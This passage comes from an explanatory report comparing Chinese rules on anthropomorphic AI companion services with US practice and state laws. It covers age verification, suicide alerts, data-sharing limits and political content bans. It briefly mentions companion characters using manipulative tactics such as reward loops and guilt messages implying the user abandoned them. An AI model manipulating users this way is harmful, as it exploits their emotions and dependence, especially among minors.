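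Chinese regulators still have authority over Maoxiang after people move there, whereas OpenAI had none over Janitor AI's own model. Regulators may find that authority difficult to use. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, said only that the app "may" require age verification, and minors can register with an adult's identity number or phone number. The required safety assessment covers how long people use a service but has no separate category for emotional dependence. Latham & Watkins also thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to companies based abroad, so a foreign companion site could remain outside them even with Chinese users.

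The state's wider reach has drawbacks that a provider's policy doesn't. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security among the rules' official aims, and the rules prohibit characters from producing content that undermines national unity or violates "socialist core values". Companies must also collect emergency contacts and alert them if a user appears suicidal. This could save someone's life, but it requires the kind of monitoring that Rohrer refused to install. But the rules also bar companies from sharing conversations with third parties unless the user explicitly agrees or another law allows it. A similar rule in the United States might have prevented OpenAI from sending AI Dungeon players' stories to outside contractors without the players' knowledge.

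US states have started to address a few of the same design features. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 restrict certain manipulative tactics, including reward loops and messages in which a character acts as if the user has abandoned it, but only when they are aimed at minors.
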